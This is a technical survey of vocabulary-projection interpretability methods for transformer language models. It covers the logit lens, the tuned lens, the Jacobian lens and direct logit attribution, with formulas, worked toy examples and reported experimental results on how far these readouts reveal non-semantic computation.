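# How far vocabulary-projection methods explain transformer computation beyond semantics

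## How a transformer reads, computes and writes tokens

Vocabulary-projection methods translate a language model's internal numbers into words. A language model receives text split into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. It does this through many layers of arithmetic on long lists of unlabeled numbers. A vocabulary projection turns one of these lists, or a piece of the model's stored weights, into a score for each token, and a researcher can then read the tokens with the highest scores. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of the inner computations of neural networks and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

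The most striking results of vocabulary projection concern meaning. For example, projecting an intermediate layer can reveal the name of an animal or a country that the text never mentions. But to write fluent text, a model also has to match positions, repeat strings exactly and keep count, and these operations may not correspond to any token in the vocabulary. The architecture determines how much of them a projection can reveal.

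### One vector per position

Almost all current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude continues it with "8". That prediction comes from the last position, which holds the token "is".

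The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which contains one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "is" becomes the starting state $h_i^0$ at position $i$. Older models also added a vector for the position itself. Modern ones typically add position information later, by rotating vectors inside the attention layers (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). The starting state at "is" contains no information about legs or spiders.

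The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each has an attention part and a feed-forward part (the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron), and each part computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it:

$$m_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_i^{\ell-1}), \qquad h_i^{\ell} = m_i^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(m_i^{\ell}).$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have written at that position. They describe it as a communication channel through which all the layers exchange information, and it does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

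Before each part reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and shift: $((z-\mu)/\sigma)\odot\gamma+\beta$. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Only the division complicates the algebra, because the divisor depends on the vector itself. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) that if the divisor is treated as a constant, the rest is a linear map plus a shift, which can be merged into the neighbouring weights. Most formulas in this literature therefore leave normalisation out, as do the next few here. This ignores the fact that the same contribution counts for less once the stream has grown large.

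### Attention as two separate operations

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. If the vector at "is" ends up containing information about spinning webs, an attention head must have moved it there. An attention layer has many heads that run in parallel. Elhage and colleagues show that running each head independently and adding the outputs is equivalent to the usual description, in which the heads' results are joined end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix. They also show that each head does two jobs that can be studied separately.

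The first is choosing where to attend. For a destination position $i$ and every source position $j \le i$, the head computes a score from the two residual-stream vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q h_i)^{\top}(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{h_i^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,h_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

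The matrix $W_Q$ produces a "query" from the destination, and $W_K$ produces a "key" from the source. The head's internal width, $d_{\text{head}}$, is often 64 or 128. The result depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, which is called the QK circuit. The table of weights $A$ is called the attention pattern.

The other job is moving content. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head takes from an attended position and in what form it writes it at the destination:

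$$\text{head}(h)_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j.$$

Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to show how cleanly a head's attention pattern can be separated from the information the head moves. The model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, each head is a linear function of the vectors it reads. In the small attention-only models they studied, this makes the scores over the vocabulary a linear function of the input tokens.

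This separation can cause errors. In a one-layer model, a head that attends from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", and then makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely, helps to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because the content it moves from "keep" does not depend on which word the head attends from.

An OV circuit writes a vector into the residual stream. Vocabulary projection can be applied to that vector, though the result may not be interpretable. A QK circuit produces weights over positions, which affect what the head writes. The choice of position is never written to the stream as a separate vector, so there is no such vector to project.

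### From the MLP to a probability

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector $m_i$ by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a non-linear function $g$ to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, which gives $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} m_i)$. Each entry after the non-linearity is a neuron, and each neuron adds a fixed vector, its column of $W_{\text{out}}$, in proportion to its activation. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many current models use a gated variant, and some, such as the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), replace the single MLP with many "experts" and send each token through a few of them. The non-linearity prevents us from multiplying the whole network out into a single readable matrix.

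After the last layer $L$, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, the logits. Each row of $W_U$ is a vector belonging to one token, and the token's logit is the inner product of that row with the normalised stream. A last softmax converts logits into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_i^{L}), \qquad p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}.$$

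Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the token probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. In the example, the row for "8" produces the highest logit. The sampler picks a token, appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next position.

### Why the states in between might be legible

Because every update is an addition, one can unroll the final vector into its parts. With the last normalisation held fixed and left out of the notation, the logits at position $i$ are

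$$z = W_U h_i^{0} + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_U\,\text{head}(h)_i + \sum_{\text{layers}} W_U\,\text{MLP}(m_i).$$

Each head and each MLP adds its own term to the output scores. This term is the component's direct effect, which doesn't pass through later layers. Its indirect effect is whatever it changes by altering what later layers compute. A head in the middle of the network writes into the same vector that $W_U$ is eventually applied to, and no later layer replaces that vector entirely. It is therefore reasonable to apply $W_U$ early, to the unfinished sum, and see which words score highest, a method called the logit lens.

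Projecting intermediate vectors through $W_U$ is reasonable, but Elhage and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it always shows what the model is computing. A layer may write information for a later layer in directions that have little effect on the output of $W_U$. They found that the embedding and unembedding matrices of large models are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most of the space free for passing information between layers. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space by writing the negative of what they read, so a vector present in a middle layer may be gone by the last one.

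A transformer with no layers computes $W_U W_E$, which can at best approximate how often one token follows another. So $W_U$ does not undo $W_E$, even before the first layer, and applying $W_U$ to the stream right after "Barack" is embedded should give something like "Obama".

Some of the newest models keep several residual streams side by side, including DeepSeek-V4 and *Motif 3* (2026), which uses four. The update becomes $X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$, where $X$ stacks the streams and the model computes the mixing matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ partly from its input. Each layer still adds to the streams, but its contribution passes through a series of mixing steps before reaching the output, and these steps differ from text to text. Peng, Rai and colleagues warn in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry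 over directly. Nearly everything known about vocabulary projection comes from single-stream models.

### Meaning is one question, readability another

Here, a computation is semantic if it operates on what words mean, as in translating a word or inferring "spider" from "spins webs". It is non-semantic if it operates on something else, such as position, order, repetition, length, formatting or confidence. Examples include repeating a string of random tokens and breaking a line before it gets too long.

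*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found partly separate attention heads for copying single tokens and for copying whole words as units, in four models of about seven to eight billion parameters. With the word-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7b lost accuracy at translation, synonyms and antonyms but still copied nonsense. With the token-copying heads disabled instead, it failed to copy nonsense but still translated. It could copy ordinary English in both cases, since either set of heads is enough for that. When Llama-3-8b was asked to repeat a Python loop with 32 token-copying heads disabled, it wrote an equivalent list comprehension, which kept the meaning but not the wording. Some heads score on both the token-copying and word-copying measures, and disabling the token-copying heads had a less clear-cut effect in one of the four models, Pythia-6.9b.

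The examples in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* show that a lens can reveal some non-semantic computations and miss some semantic ones. The paper uses the Jacobian lens, which corrects each layer for its average effect on the output. Arithmetic has little to do with word meaning, but the lens still reveals its intermediate results. Given the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

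When Claude continues a passage about past events, it uses the right tense, so it is using information about when the events happened. The word "past" never appears in the lens during this task, but it does when Claude is asked when the events took place. Other concepts have no single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, can appear only as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and a more abstract idea may be spread over so many tokens that nobody would recognise it.

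A lens can reveal a quantity in one task but not in another. When Claude continues a text of fixed line width, it breaks the lines at about the right column, but no numbers appear in the lens output. When asked how long the lines are, it answers correctly, and numbers do appear. Line length is equally non-semantic in both cases. Whether a lens can read information depends on how the model represents it, and that format can change with the task.

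### Instruments for testing a readout

A readout may also show a word that is present in the vector but doesn't affect the answer. Researchers have to intervene in the computation to find out whether it does.

**Ablation** removes a component or a direction during a run, and the change in output measures how much that part mattered. One can replace a head's output with zeros, with its average over many texts (as Feucht and colleagues did), or with its output on a different prompt. To ablate a direction $v$, one subtracts the part of the stream $h$ that lies along it: $h \leftarrow h - \frac{v^{\top}h}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$. Zeros can push a model into states that don't occur in ordinary use, so damage after a zero ablation may overstate a component's role. Later layers sometimes compensate for the loss, which Ferrando and colleagues discuss as self-repair, and the damage then understates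 the component's role.

**Steering** instead adds a direction $v$, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If adding a supposed "lightning" direction makes a model report that it is thinking of lightning, the direction can cause the report. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction that way without steering.

In **patching**, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies a single activation vector from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's answer changes to match the first. Peng and colleagues used a related method on a model with four residual streams, zeroing two streams at once and then restoring one. They found that similar vectors can differ in how much they affect the model's behaviour. For one pair of streams whose contents looked much alike, restoring one recovered 82 per cent of the lost behaviour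 on average, while restoring the other recovered only 67 per cent.

**Variance explained** measures how much of the variation in a model's activations a description captures. If the description reconstructs each activation $h$ as $\hat h$, the share it explains is $1 - \mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 / \mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2$, where $\bar h$ is the average activation. This measure weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of how the model uses that direction, and a small share of the variance can account for most of an effect on behaviour.

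**Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features** describe activations without starting from the vocabulary. Models appear to represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions $f_k$ and rebuilds each activation from a few of them, $h \approx b + \sum_k a_k f_k$, where most of the $a_k$ are zero and $b$ is a constant vector. Since features aren't tied to tokens, an SAE can pick up syntax or bookkeeping that the vocabulary has no word for. SAE features provide a comparison for vocabulary projection on the open question of how much of a transformer's computation its own vocabulary can describe.

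## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

The logit lens takes the residual stream after some layer $\ell$, skips all the remaining layers, and applies the model's last two steps, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{lens}(h^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{\ell})\big).$$

The logit lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After the last layer, these probabilities are exactly the model's prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that using the lens at an earlier layer amounts to setting all later layers' updates to zero. The method needs no training. A researcher can apply it at every layer and position of any model whose weights are available, and show the top tokens in a grid.

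### GPT-2 in 2020

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post titled *interpreting GPT*. The main example was a 48-layer version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with a stream of 1,600 dimensions. The test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

In the earliest layers, the top tokens were often nonsense, such as "Garland". In later layers they tended to become words of the right part of speech or register, and then better predictions. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" at an earlier layer and the correct "oregressive" at later layers. Later predictions were not always better. After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" partway through, but the model's final prediction was a comma, where the text has "billion". In most cases, the model's final prediction was already near the top of the ranking by the middle layers.

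GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a readout of the raw embedding returns roughly the input token itself. With separate matrices, "Barack" could give "Obama" instead. The post also found that after a single layer, the readout was already more like the final output than like the input, as measured by KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual shift from input to output, and speculated that GPT-2 turns inputs into predictions immediately and then refines them.

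In an addendum, nostalgebraist softened this claim. KL divergence is not symmetric, as a commenter noted, and the jump after the first layer was much smaller when measured from the input's side. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, so the stream still contained traces of them even though they had left the top of the list.

Those traces may matter for copying. One test text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the input token kept a strikingly high rank, so the network had evidently retained it well enough to copy it later. The lens showed the result of this non-semantic computation but not the matching that located the earlier phrase.

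Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, later measured the sharpening on Wikipedia text in four models, using the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the final output. Later layers changed almost 80 per cent of those early predictions. Gupta and colleagues interpret them as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has gathered much context. But a lens trained to match the final output would also learn to predict common words wherever a layer contains little usable information, so some of the pattern may come from the lens. They report ablations of the lens in support of their interpretation.

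### A worked example with three tokens

A two-dimensional model is enough to show why the logit lens works and how it can go wrong. The model has no normalisation, and its vocabulary is "cat", "dog" and "the", with output vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. Each token's logit is the inner product of the state with that token's output vector.

| State | cat | dog | the | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
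| $(2,1)$ | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | cat |
| $(2,1)+(-1,3)=(1,4)$ | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | dog |
| $(1,2)$: the first state with its coordinates exchanged | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | dog |

In the first row, the lens ranks "cat" highest. A layer then adds $(-1,3)$, which moves "dog" to the top, so the early readout described the early state correctly but predicted the output poorly.

The third row shows a different kind of error. Suppose the middle layers store the two coordinates in the opposite order, so that the content of $(2,1)$ is stored in the stream as $(1,2)$. The layers that use it have weights suited to that order. Just before the unembedding, one more layer adds $(b-a,\,a-b)$ to its input $(a,b)$, which restores the usual order. The model still outputs "cat" with the same logits as before, but the lens, applied to $(1,2)$, ranks "dog" highest. The content is the same word in both cases, so the failure doesn't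 depend on whether the computation concerns meaning.

*interpreting GPT* points out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and perform exactly the same computation, but the lens would stop working. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 might not do this, though neither rules it out. Each layer adds to its input, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and that only the last layers have to align with $W_U$.

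### Direct logit attribution

The same arithmetic works on each vector summed into the stream. In the example, the update $(-1,3)$ has logits of $-1$ for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "the". Adding these to the earlier state's logits of 2, 1 and 1.5 gives the final logits. Direct logit attribution does this for every attention head and MLP. If a component writes the vector $c$, and $w_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $t$, the component contributes $w_t^{\top}c$ to that token's logit, up to normalisation. Since only differences between logits affect the output probabilities, researchers often compare two tokens. Here the update contributes 4 to the lead of "dog" over "cat" and the earlier state contributes $-1$, for a final lead of 3.

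All the components share one normalisation divisor. Attribution holds it fixed at its value in the actual run, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes, so the contributions still add up to the right total. But a component's contribution does not equal how much the output would change if that component were removed, because removing it would also change the divisor.

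Suppose the toy model divides by the root mean square. For the final state $(1,4)$ this is 2.92, so attribution assigns the update $3/2.92 = 1.03$ of the logit for "dog". Without the update, the state is $(2,1)$, the divisor is 1.58, and the logit for "dog" falls from 1.37 to 0.63. The direct effect is therefore 0.74, which attribution overstates by 39 per cent.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in a real model. For a component $c$ and final stream $r$, the true direct effect is

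$$\text{DE}(c) = W_U\,\text{norm}(r) - W_U\,\text{norm}(r-c).$$

They computed this for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences and compared it with the attribution score for the correct next token. The average discrepancy was 49 per cent of the average size of the effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 66. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing each normalisation with a fixed linear map, and the discrepancy dropped to zero. In a control model that received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation, the discrepancy was 58 per cent.

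An error of this size may not change the order of the components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) used the logit lens to study how GPT-2 completes a span of years with a later year. It then checked the results with a form of patching that changes only a component's direct path to the output and lets the normalisation adjust to that change. The summed effects from the two methods differed only in magnitude.

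Indirect effects are a more serious gap, because attribution gives a component no credit for them, however much the prediction depends on them. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) acknowledges that its own attribution has this limit and also finds that attribution gives late layers too much credit. The later half of the network received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components changed 32 per cent of predictions for the later half and 29 per cent for the earlier.

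Later layers can also cancel a contribution that attribution has already counted. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer write roughly the negative of what one first-layer head wrote, and together they remove about 91 per cent of its output. On average, they cancel about 61 per cent of that head's apparent contribution to the top token's lead over the runner-up.

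When a sentence about a cupboard ends "either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and attribution gives a first-layer head a high score for favouring "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times and the score stayed about the same, so the head was not using the sentence to choose the word. Other heads with high scores changed sharply under the same test. This is one head in one small model, but the attribution score alone did not reveal the problem. They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching, which also captures indirect effects.

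### Constant biases, noisy layers and differences between models

Some of what appears in a readout comes from the lens. Because of LayerNorm's learned shift $\beta$, the lens computes

$$W_U\Big(\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma\Big) + W_U\beta.$$

The second term is the same for every text, position and layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that it raises the probability of common words. In GPT-2 small, its token scores have a rank correlation of 0.78 with the tokens' frequency in the training text. Removing $\beta$ raised the KL divergence between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest versions of GPT-2, the divergence rose only to 0.17.

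In BERT-base, a related model that fills in missing words, the hidden states were almost perpendicular to $\beta$, the shift added by the final LayerNorm. The preference for common words was largely absent from the hidden states until $\beta$ was added. If a lens on GPT-2 small returns "the" at an early layer, the word may therefore come from $\beta$ rather than from the hidden state. Including $\beta$ is appropriate when estimating what the model would output at that layer, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what the hidden state contains. RMSNorm usually has no such shift, so the problem mainly affects models with LayerNorm.

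Later layers may also add much the same vector on every text. The model can come to rely on this vector, but the lens leaves it out. If the later layers of the toy model always add $(0,2)$, the state $(2,1)$ ends as $(2,3)$ and produces "dog", while the lens shows "cat" every time. Belrose and colleagues measured the KL divergence between GPT-Neo-2.7B's average readout and its average final prediction, and found 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared was 0.0068 bits. Such a large and systematic gap makes it hard to interpret a sequence of readouts as a model revising its beliefs as evidence comes in.

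The way models store information also changes with depth. Belrose and colleagues found that the more layers separated two hidden states, the less similar their statistics were, often with a sharp change at the final layer. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with very large values appeared at layer 4 and dominated the variation from that layer on.

This problem is worst in early layers. In the Claude models that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines, the logit lens gives no meaningful readouts up to about layer 33 and misses most intermediate results between about layers 38 and 58. It begins to show them from about layer 62 and converges on the next token in the final few layers. On a question where the model must first identify Mars and then answer "red", the lens shows both words in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below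 layer 58. Its output is mostly noise throughout when the input is a protein sequence or a face drawn in text characters. The paper still calls the logit lens "a very useful tool" in practice.

Results from one model family may not carry over to another. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even with a variant of the lens that keeps the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, the opposite of what nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) uses the logit lens to compute a measure of signal strength, which peaks at layer 13 in GPT-OSS-20B but stays flat from layer 0 to layer 33 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

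Where the lens works, its simplicity can be an advantage. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used it to choose the layer at which to steer Gemma-2-2B. The chosen layer matched or nearly matched the best layer found by exhaustive search for four of five task families, while a tuned lens matched it for only one.

### What a readout licenses

A readout shows only which token the state would favour if processing stopped at that layer and the model applied its final normalisation and unembedding. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) frames this as a question about what the model would choose if it had to commit at that layer. In ordinary use, processing continues, and later layers may overwrite the top token or rely on information that ranks far down the list or has no word-aligned direction.

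Lincroft and colleagues showed that later layers can use a state to produce an answer other than the token the logit lens ranks first. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at the token "Tower". When they copied that state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

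## Correcting the readout with the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens failed on the toy model in two cases: when the middle layers stored the coordinates in swapped order, and when the later layers always added the vector $(0,2)$. A matrix can correct the first failure, and an added constant vector can correct the second. The tuned lens learns both from data, while the Jacobian lens uses only a matrix, computed from the model's derivatives. The two lenses often produce different words for the same state.

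### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues gave each layer $\ell$ a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, and applied them before the model's own final steps:

$$\text{tuned}_\ell(h^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h^{\ell}+b_\ell)\big).$$

They left the model's weights alone and trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction $p$, on average over ordinary text:

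$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,\text{tuned}_\ell(h^{\ell})\big)\Big].$$

Training starts from the identity matrix, so the tuned lens is initially the same as the logit lens, and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The lens is trained to match the model's prediction rather than the actual next word, because a probe trained on correct answers can learn things that the model hasn't. In the toy model, training would find the matrix that swaps the coordinates in the first case and $b=(0,2)$ in the second.

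The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its average readout was much closer to the model's average prediction. It also gave sensible predictions in the early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens failed. A correction trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with little loss. On a set of conversations, corrections trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well for Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as corrections trained on Vicuna itself. This suggests that fine-tuning barely changed the format in which the model stores its predictions.

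Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens relied on the same information as the model. They found the directions that most influenced the lens's readout and ablated them in the model. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

The tuned lens predicts the model's output well, but this is a drawback for seeing the steps before it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found it less useful for this than the plain logit lens. When Claude must identify Mars before it can answer "red", the tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onward (layers are numbered by percentage of depth). "Mars" appears only at some layers, and further down the list. On a protein sequence, the tuned lens gives the next letter, and on a rhyming couplet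 it gives whitespace.

The training objective explains this. If an early state contains hints about what kind of word the answer will be, the tuned lens lowers its error by predicting the most likely word of that kind. Its error doesn't fall when it predicts an intermediate word that the model computes but doesn't output.

Gurnee and colleagues found that $A_\ell$ was close to the identity in the first third of the network. When they removed $b_\ell$, the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens almost disappeared. Because $b_\ell$ is the same for every text, the tuned lens's advantage at these layers gives no information about the text the model is reading.

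### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how later layers respond to a small change in a state. A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives. Here its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives how fast coordinate $i$ of the final stream at position $t'$ changes as coordinate $j$ of the layer-$\ell$ stream at position $t$ changes. The J-lens averages these matrices over prompts, over positions $t$, and over the same and later positions $t'$:

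$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h^{\ell})\big).$$

The Jacobian for a single text combines a vector's general effect on what the model is likely to say with effects specific to that text. Averaging over texts is meant to keep the general part. Setting $J_\ell = I$ gives the logit lens.

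Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, sampled from text resembling the training data. The computation has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one coordinate $i$ of the final stream, add up its values at all positions, and use backpropagation to find how this sum depends on every stored vector.
3. Average the result over source positions $t$. This gives row $i$ of the prompt's matrix, for all layers at once.
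4. Repeat for every coordinate, then average the matrices over prompts.

A position can't influence earlier ones, so the sum in step 2 covers only outputs at the same or later positions. *REVEAL* (2026) warns against replacing this sum with an average, because averaging generally changes how much weight each source position gets. The sum gives more weight to the effects of early positions, because more text follows them.

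The Jacobian lens (J-lens) requires no training, but fitting it takes many backward passes. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fitting a J-lens to Qwen3.5-9B with 100 prompts took about 11 hours on one GPU, and estimates that 1,000 prompts would take about 110 hours. A small sample may be enough, since a J-lens fitted with only ten prompts beat the other two lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

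In the toy model with exchanged coordinates, the last layer turns $(a,b)$ into $(b,a)$. The Jacobian is the same for every state, so averaging changes nothing:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The logits are now 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 1.5 for "the", so the J-lens recovers "cat". It doesn't fix the other error, which comes from a constant added by later layers, because the derivative of a constant is zero. If the later layers always add $(0,2)$, then $J=I$, and the J-lens ranks "cat" first for the state $(2,1)$, although the model outputs "dog". The tuned lens would predict "dog". The J-lens is right if one wants to know what the state contributes, and the tuned lens is right if one wants to know what the model will output.

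Gurnee and colleagues also tried a version of the J-lens that holds attention patterns fixed while computing derivatives, so it includes the content that heads move but ignores any change in where they attend. This version recovered intermediate words about as well, and ablating its vectors sometimes had a larger effect. The J-lens therefore seems to lose little by ignoring the QK circuits, which determine where heads attend.

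The Jacobian can also describe a single run exactly. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), Golden froze the attention weights, normalisation divisors and gates at their values for one text. The resulting matrices reproduce the final vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in models up to Qwen 3 14B, but they apply only to that text. The J-lens gives up this accuracy so that one matrix per layer can be used on any text.

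### What averaging removes

Averaging can also hide a direction that matters a great deal. Suppose that a later layer of the toy model leaves $(a,b)$ alone in half of all texts, and in the other half adds $(-2a,0)$, which turns it into $(-a,b)$. The two Jacobians and their average are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

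The state $(2,0)$ produces "cat" in the first kind of text. In the second kind it becomes $(-2,0)$, with logits of $-2$ for "cat", 0 for "dog" and $-1$ for "the", so the model outputs "dog". The first coordinate influences the output equally strongly in both cases, but $J(2,0)=(0,0)$, so the J-lens gives all three tokens the same score.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give an exact formula for how strongly the average responds to a direction $v$ of length one:

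$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect, whatever its direction. The factor $\rho_\tau$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how consistent the effects are across later positions, and $\rho_c$ does the same across contexts. In the example, the first coordinate has $a=1$ but $\rho_c=0$. Ostrow and colleagues cite the instruction "today is opposite day" as a case where the context changes what the model should do with each feature.

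In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that J-lens directions scored higher than random directions on agreement across positions and across contexts. The topic of a document keeps roughly the same effect from one position to the next, while the type of word changes quickly. A lens that averages over future positions will therefore favour topics over grammatical information. This is one reason non-semantic information may be missing from a J-lens readout even when the model relies on it. They propose variants that weight the later positions with a wave of a chosen frequency, so that faster-changing effects don't cancel.

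The average Jacobian may also not resemble any individual Jacobian. Across the same four models, individual Jacobians and their average differed visibly in how strongly they amplify different directions. So $J_\ell$ is not guaranteed to describe what the model does on a particular text.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a reason why the average might still be a good readout. Let $y=f(h)$ be the average final vector at the present and later positions, treated as a function of the state $h$. If $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, a result called Stein's lemma gives

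$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}(y,h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $y$ from $h$. Under this assumption, averaging derivatives and fitting a regression would give the same matrix. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, since a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues, who use the same lemma, note that the model's output also depends on more than one state. Information at other positions can make $h$ a good predictor of an output it doesn't cause, and a regression would still attribute that output to $h$.

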